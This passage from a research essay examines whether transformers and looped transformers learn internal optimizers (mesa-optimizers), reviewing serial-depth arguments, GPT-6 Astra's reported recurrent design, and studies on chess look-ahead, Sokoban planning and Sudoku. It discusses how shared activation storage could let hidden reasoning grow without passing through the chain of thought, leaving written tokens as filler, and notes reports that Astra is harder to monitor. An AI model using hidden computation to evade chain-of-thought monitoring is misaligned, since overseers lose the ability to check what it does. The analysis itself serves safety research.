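For an illustrative network with 60 layers, 8,192 numbers per activation and 131,072 tokens, this comes to $60 \times (52 + 17 + 17) = 5{,}160$. Looping the whole stack twice doubles it to 10,320. By Redwood Research's count, no open-source model that reasons in a chain of thought exceeds 17,000. Redwood allows slightly different operations in its circuits, so its figures are not directly comparable with those for Gemma 3. Depth in these open-source models has grown so slowly that doubling it by looping would equal years of ordinary growth.

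### Looped models in use

Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight language model from July 2026, sends every token through its 22 layers twice, which gives it the serial depth of 44 layers. Its developers found that more than two passes improved the model only slightly and made training slower and less stable.

Other published models loop more often. Huginn, a research model with 3.5 billion weights from Geiping and colleagues' *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), loops a core of four layers between two opening and two closing layers. It trained with an average of 32 loops, the equivalent of 132 layers, and can run with 64, the equivalent of 260. According to the literature survey in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, larger models have used fewer loops. The largest model in the survey, Loopie, has 20 billion weights and loops twice. Every extra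 loop uses computation that developers could put into a bigger model, so the deepest possible network may not be the best one for the money.

The most prominent case is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…* (Kahn, 2026) says that OpenAI used recurrent depth for part of the model, which the technology publication *The Information* had reported earlier that week. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the "depth of the computation graph" of its current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". His post did not mention looping, and a model with up to twice as many ordinary layers would fit the description equally well. But Kahn reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of the looped design.

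The statement can't be converted into a number of layers, because OpenAI didn't disclose GPT-4's architecture when it released the model in 2023. It also doesn't determine the number of loops, since a short stack looped many times can be as deep as a long one looped twice. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* offers a guess of three or four. In the same post, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt points out that Astra could have an adjustable number of loops that is low now and easy to raise. Huginn has such a setting, whereas deepening an ordinary transformer requires new layers and new training.

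Pachocki promised more details of the architecture. On 10 November, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that some architectural changes improve a model's reasoning without a chain of thought. On 5 December, draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) still described Astra as "reportedly being a looped transformer". Developers also read chains of thought to check what their models are doing, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

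### How shared storage can remove the bound

A limit on the number of loops per token limits hidden computation only if information has no other way to return to an earlier layer. To avoid repeating work, a transformer stores some of each layer's activations for every token it processes. When it processes a new token, each layer reads what that same layer stored for earlier tokens. Information can therefore move to later tokens and later layers, but it can return to the first layer only as a written token. However long the text is, a hidden path cannot pass through more layers than the model has.

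A looped transformer keeps this property if each pass has its own storage, as in Nanbeige4.2-3B. Its developers also tried letting the two passes share storage, which halved the memory required, but the model performed worse.

Sharing can let results from a later pass feed into an earlier pass at the next token. Suppose the illustrative 60-layer network loops twice, and the second pass overwrites what the first pass stored. When the model generates its next token, the first pass reads results from the previous token's second pass. Both passes build on those results, and the following token continues from there. Each token lengthens the hidden path by about 60 layers, or 20 search steps. After 1,000 tokens, the path could be about 20,000 steps long, as many as in the run with a chain of thought, but the search would not need to pass through the text, so the written tokens could be filler.

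Geiping and colleagues describe a scheme of this kind for Huginn, in which later loops reuse a limited number of storage slots, and note that it makes the computation deeper than the current number of loops. Such a model resembles a recurrent network because its hidden serial depth grows with the length of the text. Pachocki's statement about Astra does not specify how the model stores activations, or whether the depth refers to one token or a whole run. If it refers to one token, a hidden path could still grow with every token the model writes.

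## Does training turn transformers into optimizers?

A transformer can express many kinds of search, but training still has to find one. A 2025 forum post, *Against Yudkowsky’s evolution analogy for AI x-risk [unfinished]*, argues that this is unlikely in a standard transformer because of how it uses its weights. An optimization algorithm repeats a cycle of producing a candidate, evaluating it and moving on to the next. A programmer writes that cycle once and puts it in a loop. A transformer applies each layer's weights to all tokens in parallel, so no layer receives its own output within a forward pass. If a search needs 20 cycles in a row, training has to build the cycle in 20 different places.

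This undercuts the argument that training favours mesa-optimizers because they are short. In the earlier maze example, the path-finder took 20,000 bits and the list of turns took 100,000. If nearly all of the path-finder is one cycle and the network has to store 20 copies of that cycle, the path-finder takes about 400,000 bits, which is longer than the list. The post adds that a study Hubinger and colleagues cited as evidence of a simplicity bias concerns simple mappings from input to output, which may come from complicated procedures.

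The copies are also a problem for reachability. The author thinks it would take a large coincidence for gradient descent to make many layers implement matching parts of one loop. On this view, the problem was easier for evolution because a single mutation can produce a physical structure that then operates repeatedly for a lifetime.

The author makes an exception for recurrent networks, which reuse their weights, and finds them somewhat more worrying. The exception should extend to looped transformers, because running the stack twice would cut the 20 copies to 10.

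### Two replies to the looping objection

One commenter pointed out that a chain of thought is itself a loop that reuses all the weights for every token, so the objection fails for the run as a whole. The author agreed that a model can write down several possible actions, rank them and pick one, but regarded this as different from an optimizer inside a forward pass. Whether the model pursues a goal it has written down still depends on its weights, and it may refuse. The objection therefore applies only to single forward passes.

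Another commenter argued that even in a transformer, training can easily find one kind of optimization, because a layer of self-attention is close to a step of gradient descent. If one such step lowers the training loss, training will reinforce it whether or not any other layer does something similar, so layers can learn the step one at a time. The argument is weaker for a path-finding algorithm, since a single cycle of it may not lower the loss. The commenter conceded that most other optimization algorithms could still be prohibitively hard to learn.

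Both replies are about the architecture. A participant in a forum discussion of GPT-3, apparently Hubinger, argued from the task instead, writing that language modelling "ticks all of the boxes necessary to produce mesa-optimizers". The participant reasoned that training updates the weights only after the model has made its prediction, so the model has to learn whatever it needs from the prompt during the run. Another participant thought this proved little, because a network that plays Pong also has to detect where the ball is before it moves, and nobody calls that a learning algorithm.

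### Gradient descent in the activations

The best evidence for optimization within a forward pass is in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), where von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next item in artificial sequences. In the simplest task, each item $s_t$ was a list of numbers, and multiplying it by a matrix gave the next item. The matrix was fixed within each sequence but differed between sequences, so the model had to infer it from the items it had seen. In harder tasks, the model saw only part of each item, or a neural network generated the sequence.

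A natural way to estimate the matrix is to choose the $\Phi$ with the smallest squared error on the sequence so far,

$$L_t(\Phi) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \rVert^2.$$

Starting from $\Phi = 0$, one step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ gives the prediction

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = \eta \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} s_{t'+1}\,(s_{t'}^\top s_t).$$

In words, compare the current item with each earlier one, and add up what followed, weighted by similarity. A layer of linear attention does exactly this. (Standard attention also passes the similarities through the softmax function, which turns them into positive weights that sum to one.)

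The sequence 1, 2, 4, where each number is twice the last and the next should be 8, shows how further layers could help by each taking another step. With a step size of 0.1, the first step moves the estimated multiplier from 0 to 1, which predicts 4. The second moves it to 1.5 and predicts 6, and the third moves it to 1.75 and predicts 7. The estimate exists only in the activations, and the trained weights don't change.

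von Oswald and colleagues first showed by construction that suitable weights exist, which places the algorithm in the expressible set $E$. They then looked for it in trained models:

- In a network with one layer of linear attention, the trained weights had almost exactly the predicted pattern, and the outputs matched one gradient step with a learned step size and starting point.
- In a six-layer network, they could replace the 3,200 weights of each attention head with an expression that had 16 adjustable numbers and lose almost nothing.
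- Linear probes, which are simple read-outs fitted to the activations, recovered the next item more and more accurately from deeper layers. This is what one would expect if every layer improves the estimate.
- In standard transformers of three and seven layers, with softmax and all the usual parts, prediction error fell along the sequence almost exactly as it does for three and seven steps of the theoretical algorithm.

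For the last comparison, the researchers tuned the theoretical algorithm to predict well rather than to imitate the transformer, which makes the match between the two harder to dismiss as curve-fitting. The deeper networks had learned a faster method than plain gradient descent, in which the layers also transform the inputs so that a step gets closer to the best answer. The standard models also had to assemble their own training examples, which their first layer learned to do by pairing each item with the one before it.

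Unusually for this literature, the study varied serial depth while keeping the kind of task and the next-item training the same. More layers brought more optimization steps and lower error, though the deeper networks also had more weights. The comparison shows that a wider range lets the learned algorithm optimize further, but it doesn't show whether a wider range makes an optimizer more likely to appear, because even the one-layer network learned to take a gradient step.

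### What the critique disputes

The person who raised the looping objection dropped it because of work like this, then took it up again after reading an Alignment Forum critique of two earlier papers. In one of those papers, von Oswald's group trained transformers directly on regression problems, in which the prompt contains a whole data set of number pairs.

The critic accepted the result for one layer of linear attention but thought it less surprising than it sounds, because a gradient step for a linear model is a linear operation, and a linear layer can represent any linear operation. With more layers, the trained networks no longer matched plain gradient descent, and the group had to introduce a variant with an extra parameter. The group had also measured how the outputs of the network and of gradient descent respond to small changes in the input, and the critic pointed out that in its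 published figures for softmax attention the two responses never aligned completely. The critic also noted that two models can make the same predictions without running the same algorithm.

The critic also questioned how relevant regression is to language models. A language model given three questions about capital cities and their answers has already learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany. It only has to identify the kind of question being asked, and it isn't obvious how to write that as a regression. The second paper did study GPT models, but the critic found that it mostly rearranged the formula for attention and called the result gradient descent, which one can do for any attention layer.

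The 2023 paper answers part of this. Its models were trained only to predict the next item, took ordinary single items as input, and included standard transformers. For the standard transformers, however, the evidence is still a match in error and successful probes, which is weaker than reading the algorithm off the weights as in the one-layer case. The sequences are also artificial, and the squared-error loss suits least squares. It would be hard to get from these results to a claim about GPT-3, let alone today's models.

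### Does fitting a line count as search?

Suppose the finding is right, and the network does take gradient steps on a squared error. To meet the 2019 definition, it needs a space of options to search and an objective represented inside the network. The space is the set of all matrices $\Phi$, but the objective is harder to locate.

In a forum exchange about such results, one commenter distinguished a program that can take the derivative of any function from one that computes a particular function which happens to be a derivative. The transformers are the second kind. Nobody could give them a different error measure, such as absolute error, and have them minimize that instead. The commenter argued that unless an optimizer must be able to accept different objectives, every program counts as one, because one can always invent a function that is maximized by whatever the program does.

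According to the reply, it makes sense to define an optimizer as a search that can be given a new target, but it is unclear how much retargeting is enough, such as whether a circuit that could switch between three error measures would qualify. The strict reading also has trouble with ordinary programs that fit a line to data. The programmer often works out the derivative on paper and writes only the result into the code, so the finished program never computes the squared error either, yet most people would call it an optimizer.

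So the networks probably qualify as optimizers only if "represented" is read loosely. Either way, they are far from what worried Hubinger and colleagues. A least-squares fit doesn't model anything outside the sequence, and its objective measures only how well a matrix predicts the next item. But the networks are a counterexample to the broad claim that gradient descent can't build a repeated optimization procedure in an architecture without a loop.

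### An optimizer built into the layer

If attention layers approximate a least-squares fit over many steps, designers can instead build in a layer that solves the problem directly. *MESANET* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) uses such layers in language models with up to a billion weights. At every token, each of these layers finds the linear map that best fits the text so far, using a standard numerical solver that normally runs for 30 steps. When the solver was allowed to stop once it was accurate enough, it averaged about nine steps with no loss in performance.

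In the comparison with other architectures, all models had the same backbone, number of weights, tokenizer, data and order of data, and each had its own tuned learning rate. The billion-weight MesaNet predicted text about as well as the transformer on average, and better than the earlier recurrent models. But it was clearly worse than the transformer at recalling facts from its input, scoring 41.8 against 52.3.

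This is close to a clean experiment on architecture, but it can't test the 2019 claim, because training did not have to find the optimizer. In the 2019 terminology, the optimizer is hard-coded, like the tree search in AlphaZero. Training does choose the problem each layer solves, by learning which quantities the map should connect. The paper also describes the objectives as learned and the optimizers as given. Building in the optimizer separates two risks that the word "mesa-optimizer" usually combines. Developers who build in the search know where it is and how long it runs, but they may not know what it optimizes for.

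### Looking ahead in chess

Chess involves planning, unlike least squares. The 2019 commenters disagreed about whether AlphaZero's network searched by itself. Researchers have since examined the inner workings of the network in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero. This network is a transformer that treats the squares of the board as tokens.

Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, picked tactical puzzles that have one best line and are hard to judge without considering later moves. They replaced the network's activations on one square at a time with activations from a slightly altered position. Replacing them on squares where future moves would land had an outsized effect on whether the network chose the right first move. Removing single attention connections that carried information between those squares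 also hurt its performance disproportionately. A probe predicted the best move two turns ahead from the network's activations with 92% accuracy.

Look-ahead along one line is only part of a search, and Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela compares different lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the network looks ahead along several lines. It could process positions up to seven moves ahead, though its look-ahead varied a lot from one position to another.

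Even when a network can look ahead, the result may not decide its move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the look-ahead tests on puzzles where the network's middle layers find the solution and later layers discard it. It concludes that learned priors, or habits about which moves tend to be good, override the look-ahead. This resembles the stack of heuristics with some search-like abilities that *Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicted, and is a poor fit for a mesa-optimizer that simply plays whichever move its search rates highest.

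These studies examine trained networks of a single type, so they don't compare narrow and wide ranges. Chess may also favour look-ahead more than most tasks do, as Jenner and colleagues acknowledge. Leela's training favours it further, because the network learns to predict moves that a hard-coded tree search selected. The network developed some look-ahead even though the built-in search might have made it unnecessary, perhaps because imitating a search is easier for a network that can do a little searching itself.

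### Planning in Sokoban and on graphs

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can make a level unsolvable with one wrong push. *Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network that Plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque et al., 2024) studies a network that runs its recurrent layers several times before each move. In difficult levels, the network learned to walk in circles first, which gave it extra computation before it made moves it couldn't undo. Probes could predict its later actions from its internal state, and using the probes to change that state changed its actions.

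In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush and colleagues traced how the plan forms. The network represents the routes it expects boxes to take, and extends them forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. They found that this process strongly resembles parallel bidirectional search, a standard planning method. It is much closer to the 2019 definition than a least-squares fit is, and it occurred in the kind of architecture that Hubinger and colleagues had singled out. Still, both studies centre on one recurrent design. They show that such a network can learn to plan, but they don't measure how much the recurrence contributed.

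Transformers can learn a search too, but not reliably. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers to find paths through graphs, which are networks of points joined by links. With the right mix of training examples, the models succeeded, and the researchers could extract the algorithm. For each point, the model keeps a set of the points reachable from it. Each layer merges these sets, so the distance searched can grow exponentially with the number of layers, as in the doubling search that a looped transformer can express.

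On larger graphs, training increasingly failed to find this algorithm. Adding weights didn't solve the problem, and neither did letting the models write out the search step by step. The comparison across model sizes kept the task and training method fixed, so it bears on the 2019 claim more directly than the chess and Sokoban work. But a larger model mainly has more storage, and the result concerns how well the models learned a task that demands search. The result most clearly shows that the reachable set $R$ can be much smaller than $E$. The case for calling the successful models mesa-optimizers is also weak, since they work out which points are connected and don't rank plans by a score.

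### Looped models that solve Sudoku

Small looped transformers now solve very hard Sudoku puzzles. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (Li, Muhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduced InfiLoop, a model with 7 million weights that applies the same two layers repeatedly. After training on 1,000 puzzles, each in 1,000 variants, it solved 97.9% of more than 400,000 test puzzles.

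Most looped models pass the full output of each loop to the next, so one bad update can wipe out a good partial solution. InfiLoop blends the new output $z_t$ into its running state $h$ instead,

$$h_t = h_{t-1} + \gamma_t\,(z_t - h_{t-1}),$$

where $\gamma_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on a learned score for the new output. A high score lets the output replace most of the old state, and a low one leaves the state nearly unchanged.

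Li and colleagues compared InfiLoop with TRM, a looped model without this connection, under the same loop schedule. TRM's accuracy peaked at 62.2% after 468 layers and fell to 58.1% after 1,872, while InfiLoop reached 90.9% at that depth. TRM lost almost a fifth of its solutions within 36 updates of first reaching them, while InfiLoop lost none. InfiLoop kept improving beyond 20,000 steps. These steps appear to be executed layers, which would make about 770 updates of 26 layers each.

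It is unclear whether the model searches. Li and colleagues report that the learned connection discounts outputs while the puzzle is unsolved, accepts the output that completes it, and then freezes the state. This looks like testing candidates, with the learned score as the objective. However, the designers built the scoring step into the architecture, and the score might only reflect how settled the grid is. The model also improves over thousands of steps, but so would a procedure that keeps ruling out clashing digits and never compares two candidate solutions. A trace of the model placing a digit, reaching a contradiction and going back would be evidence of search.

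*Proximal Targets* (2026) did examine the inside of a looped Sudoku model, but it doesn't supply this. It uses puzzles with many correct answers and trains each pass to move the current draft toward a nearby answer. In one version, a conventional search program supplies that answer, so the search happens in the training process and the model learns from its results. In another version, removing a single attention head cut the share of solved puzzles to between 8% and 19%. The loop converges because a finished grid is a fixed point, which the next pass leaves unchanged. This explains why the model stops, but not how it chooses its digits.

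InfiLoop and TRM both loop, so the contrast between them is about how to connect the loops. Comparing a different looped model with feedforward models comes closer to varying range itself. In the reported results, feedforward models solve 2.6% of the same hard Sudoku puzzles, and looping raises this to over 99%. That is a large gain in accuracy, but no one has shown that the extra loops run a search.
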